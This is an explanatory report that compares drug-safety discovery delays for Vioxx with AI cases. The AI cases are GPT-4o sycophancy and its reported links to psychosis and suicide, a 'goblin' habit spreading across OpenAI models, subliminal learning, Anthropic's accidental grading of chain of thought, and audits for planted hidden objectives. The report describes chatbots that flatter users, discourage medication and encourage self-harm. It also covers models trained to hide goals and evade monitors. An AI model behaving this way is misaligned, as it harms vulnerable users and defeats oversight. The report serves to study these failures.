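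Graham and colleagues then estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. American pharmacies had dispensed 106.7 million prescriptions for the drug, 17.6% of them for high doses. The researchers assumed that high doses multiplied the risk by five, as in VIGOR, and standard doses by two, as in APPROVe. They applied these multipliers to background rates of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year.

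The estimate depends heavily on the multipliers. If Graham and colleagues had used their own results from Kaiser Permanente, 3.58 for high doses and 1.47 for standard ones, the estimate would have fallen by almost half, to about 48,000 to 77,000. But those results compare rofecoxib with celecoxib, which a later trial found also raised the risk, so they may understate the harm. An earlier version of the study, which the FDA put online in November 2004, estimated more than 27,000 extra cases from 1999 to 2003.

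The number of deaths is even less certain. Graham and colleagues cited a national fatality rate of 44%, which would imply roughly 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 heart attacks but only 10,000 deaths. Neither VIGOR nor APPROVe found a difference in deaths from heart disease, but both trials were too small to rule one out. APPROVe had ten deaths in each group.

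### The disputes over undisclosed data

The VIGOR paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib. The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* learned of them in 2001 but assumed they had happened too late to include. In *Expression of Concern* (2005), Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen reported that this assumption was wrong. A memorandum obtained through the lawsuits showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. Someone had also deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before its submission.

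The missing cases made little difference to the overall result, because the relative risk without them was already 4.25. They mattered more to a second reassuring claim in the paper. Bombardier and colleagues had reported that patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts, but were not, made up 4% of participants and had 38% of the heart attacks. Among everyone else, the difference between the drugs was not statistically significant. All three missing heart attacks were in that larger group, and they raised its relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00. The difference was still not statistically significant, but the editors called the distinction between the two groups misleading. Describing the result as a benefit of naproxen probably delayed recognition of the danger more than the omission did.

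Critics found similar problems in other trials. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* says the published report of the ADVANTAGE trial omitted some participants' deaths. The report's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later said that Merck had run the trial, written the initial paper and sent it to him for editing. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, Merck's internal analysis of two Alzheimer's trials in April 2001 found a significant increase in deaths, but the company did not promptly publish this finding or disclose it to the FDA. The published papers on those trials described the drug as "well tolerated".

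Merck spokesman Michael Heinley, in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (2006), called any suggestion that the company had acted improperly "simply false" and said its marketing had given balanced information about risks and benefits.

### Settlements and sales

In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle around 50,000 lawsuits. In 2011 it agreed to pay the US government and individual states another $950 million and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. NEJM's *Merck Pleads Guilty and Pays $950 Million for Illegal Promotion of Vioxx* (2011) explains that the plea concerned Merck's promotion of the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use, not heart attacks. The civil part of the settlement did cover statements by Merck's representatives about the drug's effects on the heart. JURIST's *DOJ and Merck reach settlement agreement in Vioxx suit* (2011) reports that the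 company denied that the settlement was an admission of liability and said it had acted in good faith.

By then Merck had paid nearly $6 billion in settlements, compared with more than $11 billion in Vioxx sales, according to ProgramBusiness' *Merck agrees to pay $950 million settlement in Vioxx charge*. Sales are not profit, and the settlement total excludes Merck's legal fees. But at $2 billion a year, sales would have totaled about $6.5 billion between June 2001, when Ross and colleagues think the risk was detectable, and the withdrawal. The prospect of such settlements may therefore be a weak incentive to withdraw a successful drug early, especially while the evidence is still open to dispute.

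### The four dates

| Date | Heart attacks and Vioxx |
|---|---|
| First warning | Late 1990s, from concerns during development, or 2000, from VIGOR |
| Sufficient evidence | End of 2000 according to Jüni and colleagues, June 2001 according to Ross and colleagues, September 2004 according to Merck |
| Public proof | September 2004, when APPROVe stopped, with full results in February 2005 |
| Withdrawal or restriction | Warning on the American label in April 2002, withdrawal on 30 September 2004 |

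The discovery lag was a little over five years. The response delay was almost four years if Jüni and colleagues are right about when the evidence became sufficient, but there was hardly any delay if Merck is right.

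## ChatGPT and mental health: flattery noticed in days, harm still being measured

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a language model for its chatbot, ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made the model flatter users excessively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Some people had also become deluded or suicidal during long conversations with the chatbot, but this sign of a possible second defect drew wide attention only in the second half of 2025, more than a year after the launch. Researchers still do not know how often the chatbot contributed. This is hard to measure because people who never used ChatGPT also develop psychosis and die by suicide, just as people who never took Vioxx also have heart attacks.

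### The flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, it was clear from users' feedback and the company's own data that the model was flattering users and agreeing with them excessively, which researchers call sycophancy. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had also been validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

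The flattery came from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main score that limited flattery.

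Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation. The results were good, but none of the tests measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The test users seemed to like the update, but the A/B test was badly suited to finding flattery, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and was now measuring much the same approval.

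Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some of them were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway because the measurements were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' unease may look like stronger evidence in hindsight than it was, since OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar feelings about updates that turned out well. The company promised to let such impressions block a release in future, even when the measurements look good.

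Flattery was easy to discover because it appears immediately in the reply. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users, many of whom could compare the new replies with ones from a few days earlier. Nobody had to show that the flattery had injured anyone. OpenAI could also replace the model for everyone at once, whereas asbestos has to be removed from old buildings one at a time.

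### How a conversation might do harm

Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, often with delusions, which are beliefs that contrary evidence does not change. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. News reports later described people whose beliefs had grown stranger as they talked to ChatGPT. Journalists began to call this "AI psychosis", although it is not a recognised diagnosis.

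In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose how this could happen. Someone starts using a chatbot for an ordinary task, comes to trust it, and moves on to personal or philosophical subjects. The chatbot agrees with an odd idea and perhaps invents facts that support it. The person becomes more convinced, talks to the chatbot for longer, and sleeps less or sees fewer people who might object. In one reported case, a man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis began using ChatGPT for his son's school assignment and, over the next three weeks, became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula.

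Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that illness comes first. A person in early mania may sleep little and have a lot to say, and a chatbot is available all night. Heavy use would then be a symptom, though it might still make the illness worse.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes users drifting towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. That is very short compared with the decades that asbestos cancers take, so the delay before cases appear explains little of the slow discovery here. But it is long enough for a test that scores single replies to miss the problem. Attributing cases to the chatbot has been harder, and a reliable baseline would help.

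### What OpenAI counted

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many users showed signs of distress.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
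| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, give a figure of 560,000 people a week for psychosis or mania, which implies about 800 million users given the percentages above. With that many users, 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

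Neither figure is an estimate of people harmed by ChatGPT. Among 800 million people, many would be psychotic or suicidal in any week even if the chatbot did not exist. To estimate harm, researchers would need that background rate, which OpenAI did not give. Even that would not be enough, because distressed and lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. The rate could therefore be higher among users even if the conversations did them no harm or helped them.

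The counts are uncertain too. OpenAI warns that a system searching for rare conversations has to tolerate false alarms. Suppose that 500 in a million users show signs of psychosis, and that a system finds 400 of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 900 people, more than half of them by mistake. It would also miss the other 100 who show signs, so the total could be too high or too low.

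OpenAI published the estimates along with changes to its newer model, GPT-5. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But any two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. They also judged only the quality of the replies, so we can't tell from the comparison whether fewer users became ill.

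### Two searches of medical records

Østergaard and his colleagues searched more than ten million notes on 53,974 Danish psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found these terms in 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read those notes and judged that 38 patients may have been harmed by using a chatbot. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

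Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as calling the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", since staff did not ask every patient about chatbots. Mentions of harmful use rose over time, which he thinks is partly because the staff who write the notes became more aware of the problem. The study cannot show that a chatbot made anyone worse, because nobody knows how the same patients would have fared without one.

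A larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. It searched 578,058 records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from December 2022 to mid-April 2026. Of these patients, 73 had a diagnosis of psychosis and notes that mentioned AI. In 28 of the 73 (0.013% of all the patients), chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

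The researchers classified 18 of the 28 cases as ones in which the chatbot amplified existing symptoms. The chatbot seemed to have brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. Seventeen of the 28 people were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 ordinary users and eight of the 28 people with delusions about AI. People may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. But doctors may also ask more about recent habits when trying to explain a first episode, so chatbot use could be more likely to enter the notes.

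Twenty-four of the 28 cases entered the records after GPT-4o's release. The time after the release made up about 57% of the study period, so we would expect about 16 cases if they had been spread evenly. The excess is consistent with GPT-4o being unusually harmful, but also with more people using chatbots by then or more doctors having heard of AI psychosis. The notes named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. Bergson and colleagues state that their design cannot establish causation.

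They also write that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two measure different things. The first is the share of psychiatric patients whose doctors recorded a harmful interaction over more than three years, and the second is the share of all ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, whatever the cause. The 38 Danish patients are 0.07% of the patients in that study, but this closer match is meaningless for the same reason.

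### What the transcripts add

Researchers studying chatbots can sometimes read every word of a user's conversations, whereas Lenz had to rely on what mothers remembered taking during pregnancy. Shah and Morrin obtained a transcript from a British man in his thirties who came to hospital in a manic state after taking hallucinogenic mushrooms and other drugs. When he asked GPT-4o what mania was, its reply included "You're not broken. You're expanding". The chatbot also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic drug doctors had prescribed, and he refused it at first.

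The man recovered after his doctors restricted his chatbot use, but in hospital he was also sleeping properly, taking medication for part of the time and avoiding the drugs. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. There is better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment, because he gave its advice as a reason for refusing medication.

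Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Many participants came from a support group, and journalists referred others. The researchers used another language model to label the messages for 28 features they had defined, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. On a sample, the model's labels agreed with the majority of human readers 78% of the time.

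More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or excessive agreement, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as having feelings or consciousness. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases, although one passage of the paper gives 17%. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, but those with GPT-5 also contained flattery and delusional content. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o had reversed a sudden increase in flattery, but later models still tended to flatter users.

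These logs are good evidence of what chatbots wrote to people in a crisis, but much weaker evidence that the replies caused the crisis, because Moore and colleagues deliberately left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group. Lenz and Knapp's first thalidomide series also lacked a comparison group, which Weicker's controls provided. The equivalent here would be logs from equally heavy users who stayed well. If those logs contained just as much flattery, it would be harder to blame flattery for the delusions.

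Moore and colleagues also found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to express it.

The study also shows how unreliable automatic labelling can be. Two researchers checked every message that the language model had marked as suicidal or violent, and rejected 12 of the 81 suicidal labels and 51 of the 133 violent ones. OpenAI's estimates also came from an automated system, which may have a different error rate but had to detect equally rare and ambiguous statements.

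### Trials on people and on models

Controlled trials have mostly tested whether chatbots can help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot and improved significantly more than people on a waiting list. Some of the improvement may have come from the expectation of being helped. The trial also didn't cover psychosis, so it provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT worsens it.

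It would be unethical to run a trial that exposed people with early psychosis to weeks of flattery, but researchers can test the models instead by giving several of them the same invented conversation with a deluded user. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. Because researchers can keep the user's messages the same, a difference in the replies must come from the models. Such simulations can prove that a model has a harmful disposition, but they can't measure how many people it has injured.

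OpenAI could come closer to measuring injuries through A/B tests, which are a kind of randomised trial. If the company counted signs of psychosis in each group as well as users' ratings, any difference between the groups would probably come from the model version. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a group of a million users would include about 700 with such signs in a week, and a rise of a fifth would be too large to attribute to chance. The test still wouldn't show how users would fare without a chatbot, because both groups would be using one.

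### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that over several months it became his "closest confidant" (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes the company's November filing, which called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it.

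If OpenAI's account of his history is right, he was already at risk, but the conversations could still have made a difference. The referrals do not settle whether they did, because the logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain both helpful and harmful replies to people in distress. Better population studies would not settle it either, because a court has to decide one person's case.

Other claims followed, and in February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases before one judge in San Francisco. The allegations include that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The number of cases had reached 33 by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).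 One of the newer claims comes from the family of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died in April 2026.

The families' case depends heavily on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. Strict product liability can make a company pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so these rules do not apply. The families reply that the company chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this choice was a design defect. Unlike the daughters of women who took DES, the families know which company made the product, but they still have to prove that it caused the injury.

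Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also cite flattery and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. A state may be able to prove that a safety claim was misleading without proving what caused any one person's illness.

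### The four dates

| Date | Excessive flattery | Psychosis and suicide |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Before the April 2025 release, from expert testers | 2023 for delusions, from Østergaard |
| Sufficient evidence | By 27 April 2025, from users' feedback and OpenAI's data | Disputed |
| Public proof | 29 April to 2 May 2025, when OpenAI explained the problem | None by early December 2026 |
| Withdrawal or restriction | 28–29 April 2025 | No withdrawal on these grounds, but added safeguards from August 2025 |

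Specialists disagree partly because they are answering different questions. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Østergaard agrees that a causal link is hard to prove, but thinks enough is known to advise caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. As with Vioxx, advising caution takes less evidence than proving harm, so both positions are reasonable. OpenAI publicly explained the flattery less than a week after releasing the update that caused it, but the psychosis question was still unresolved more than two and a half years after GPT-4o's launch.

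## A verbal habit that spread through several OpenAI models

From November 2025, OpenAI's language models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often, usually in metaphors. The habit was harmless, but it passed from one model to the next and still affected a new model after OpenAI had found the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training.

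### Tracing the goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking for particular verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but it did not find the increases especially alarming.

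The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and both staff and users noticed it. This time OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's selectable personalities. "Nerdy", whose standing instructions described a playful and wise mentor, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. If the habit had come from an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

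The playful instructions explained part of this, but not why goblins became more common with each release. OpenAI suspected reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's replies. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to score the replies with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. We would expect about half if the words had no effect on the score.

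The replies answered the same task, so the result can't be due to some tasks tending to produce both goblins and high scores. But replies with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and that playfulness, rather than the word, may have raised their scores. The effect would be much the same, since training makes whatever tends to appear in high-scoring replies more likely. Training the same model again without that reward would be decisive, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

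### How the habit outlived its cause

The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in responses without them. OpenAI tracked responses with and without the instructions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, though from a much lower level without the instructions. All the personalities use the same underlying model, so a habit rewarded in one can appear in the others.

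The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example answers, often written by other models, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. Playful replies earned high rewards, and some of them mentioned goblins, so the model began to mention goblins more often. Some of its replies then became examples for fine-tuning, which made mentions of goblins more likely still. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

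OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. It had inherited the habit, somewhat as diethylstilbestrol harmed the daughters of women who had taken the drug.

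Staff noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and added an instruction to suppress them. The instruction appeared twice in the published text, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. It told the model never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. This reduced the behaviour without removing the disposition. OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without the instruction, for users who want the references back.

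### If there had been no word to count

A single use of the word "goblin" in an answer seems harmless. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes that identifying a tic takes repeated observations, and suggests comparing a model's prose with other writing of the same kind. But this tic is easy to recognise and resembles a signature harm, because "goblin" is rare enough in ordinary answers that a few examples make people suspicious.

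Suppose the reward had instead made the model recommend the more expensive of two similar products 52% of the time, up from 50%. Each recommendation would look normal, and no user would have reason to complain. Somebody would need to compare nearly 10,000 recommendations from each version of the model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could easily collect that many, but only if it thought to count recommendations. A new model also differs from the last one in many ways, so a general search would find many changes, with little indication of which ones mattered.

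OpenAI relied on the word at every step of its inquiry. It counted the word in each personality's responses, used it to sort the training replies, searched for it in the fine-tuning data and then filtered it out. Even someone who suspected a slight bias towards expensive products could not find it by reading individual examples. Lenz had a similar problem with thalidomide, since he could not ask mothers about the drug by name until he suspected it.

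### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering can fail even when researchers know exactly what they want to remove. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
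2. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it often names cats far more than it did before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. They found it for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

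*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student trained to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it some of the preference for cats. The researchers also tried to produce preferences by applying such shifts to a model directly. The preferences they could not produce this way, including those for raccoons and frogs, did not pass to students either.

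Researchers disagree about how easily the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to a model. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The effect also depended on the standing instructions. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test used none. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%, so a tester who left out the instructions could easily have missed the trait.

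Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reject the conclusion that LoRA causes subliminal learning. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers, a student model picked cats 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA add-on, but 3% of the time when all its weights were trained. With 500,000 lists, however, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. They chose the training settings that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show what is possible, not what ordinary training would do. Still, a developer could train on a small sample of the data, find no effect, and then get one from the full dataset.

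Skills can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered general instructions, and a student trained on those answers got better at counting letters. In one version of the experiment, the student's accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A control student, trained on an ordinary model's answers to the same 11,000 prompts, did not improve. Neither did a student built on a different model, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its own control. Direct training on letter counting raised that model's accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill, but not from unrelated answers.

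Sharing an original model therefore matters a great deal, though it may not be essential. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models. They also discuss an experiment called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model that favours something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions. Another model, which has been told the preference, then filters the answers for even subtle signs of it. The preference can still reach students built on different models, but later work found that the filter had missed faint traces that people can often recognise.

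The goblins were visible in the training data, so they are not an example of subliminal learning. But a preference for goblins might still spread after every mention of them was removed, if the remaining text came from a closely related model with the same preference. Most experiments on subliminal learning concern simple traits such as a favourite animal, and Feng and colleagues leave open which more complex behaviours can spread this way.

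### Anthropic's training error

In another case, nobody knows whether the training did any damage. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that a model is about to cheat or deceive. If the training reward also depends on this reasoning, a model may learn to leave those signs out while behaving just as badly.

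Anthropic tries to avoid this, but it disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* of 7 April 2026 that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (individual attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science, technology and mathematics. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

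Anthropic does not know how much the error affected the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets or reasoning without writing its thoughts down. In a test where models try to complete a hidden task without being caught, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time when it wrote long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. It is not clear that the error caused the increase, because it also affected Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview is much more capable in general. Anthropic judged that this and other mistakes in the model's development posed no significant safety risk, but said the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

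Critics argued that the error should have been easy to find. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that a separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. The critics think that someone who knew the reward code should not receive the reasoning would probably have found the later error by inspecting 100 random samples of the code's input. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance that 100 samples would include at least one of them is more than 99.9%. The earlier error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. The critics also praised Anthropic for disclosing the problem and noted that its safety case for the model did not rely heavily on written reasoning.

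Readers of that post disagreed about whether the error mattered. One argued that the reward for such tasks depends only on whether the model completes them, so its reasoning would make no difference. Another replied that a grader model might give a lower score if the reasoning stated an intention to cheat. Anthropic says that preference models, which rate the quality of replies, received the reasoning in some cases, so that concern applies to at least part of the training. Commenters also reported that the problem affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7, a later model, and far fewer for Opus 4.8.

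OpenAI built an automated system to scan its past training runs and found that it had made a similar mistake. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research agrees with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the affected models had learned to stop mentioning worrying things, such as a goal of seeking power. This would be hard to rule out, because the models would be leaving out the statements that would have served as evidence.

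Correcting the reward code would not necessarily remove such a habit from later models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by older Claude models, which had learned from even older ones. According to Anthropic, this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 also lists data generated by other models among the model's training material. Redwood Research warns that this practice may make flaws hard to fix in future models. A company that finds such a flaw would have to check both the code that caused it and the text its older models have already produced.

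### The four dates

For Anthropic's error, the dates refer to the exposure of the reasoning, since nobody has shown that it caused any harm.

| Date | Goblins | Anthropic's exposed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | November 2025, from a safety researcher at OpenAI | The earlier, smaller error in training Opus 4.6 |
| Sufficient evidence | Probably March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4 | By early April 2026 |
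| Public proof | 29 April 2026, from OpenAI's explanation | 7 April 2026, from Anthropic's disclosure |
| Withdrawal or repair | March 2026 for the Nerdy personality, then an added instruction for GPT-5.5 | Much reduced by Opus 4.8 in May 2026, according to commenters |

The discovery lag for the "goblin" habit was between five and six months, from the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to OpenAI's explanation on 29 April 2026, even though users could see the word on the screen.

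## Hidden behaviours found by testing, not through injuries to users

Users complained about OpenAI's goblins because they could see them. If users don't notice a disposition, someone has to search for it, usually without knowing what it is. Researchers have measured how well such searches work by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is.

### Looking for a planted objective

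Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in March 2025. They gave a model the hidden aim of writing whatever it expected the scoring systems used in training to reward, even if the user would not want it. They first trained it on invented documents about dozens of supposed quirks in those systems, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the quirks and to keep its aim secret. The model also exploited quirks left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim.

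Four teams who knew nothing about the training had three days to investigate the model. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They questioned the model, searched the data and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the aim.

Access probably explains why one team failed, though four teams are too few to rule out skill or luck. The invented documents also described the quirks openly, so anyone who searched the training data might find them. Most outside testers of commercial models are in the same position as the team that failed, because companies seldom release their training data.

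### Success rates in a larger benchmark

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, so they could repeat the search thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used either a milder or a stronger method to train each copy not to admit to the behaviour. These combinations produced four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

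The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. An investigation succeeded if at least one guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and results from a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
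| Conversation and a second AI model that writes many varied openings for the target model to continue | 58.0% |

More tools did not always help. Sometimes the investigator hardly used a tool, or could not tell useful results from noise. Tools that examine a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best prompt-based methods, although sparse autoencoders, which also examine internal activity, had helped in the 2025 experiment.

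How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered at least as much. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of searches when the model had learned the behaviour from documents, but most of the tool's advantage disappeared when the model had learned it from examples and had the stronger training against confessing.

Some behaviours were also much harder to find than others. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified a preoccupation with animal welfare in 60 of 64 searches, but excessive deference to users in only 17. If each search had a 17-in-64 chance of identifying the deference, ten searches would have a 95% chance of identifying it at least once. But they would also produce 100 guesses, and someone would have to work out which were right.

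Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues added theirs in a short period of extra training, which can leave traces inside a model that reveal what it was trained on. Their investigator also knew there was something to find, while an ordinary model might have no hidden behaviour or several. But the researchers also trained their models to conceal the behaviours, which could make them harder to find than GPT-5.4's goblin habit, which nobody trained it to hide. The success rates are therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting how often an audit of a commercial model would succeed.

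### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

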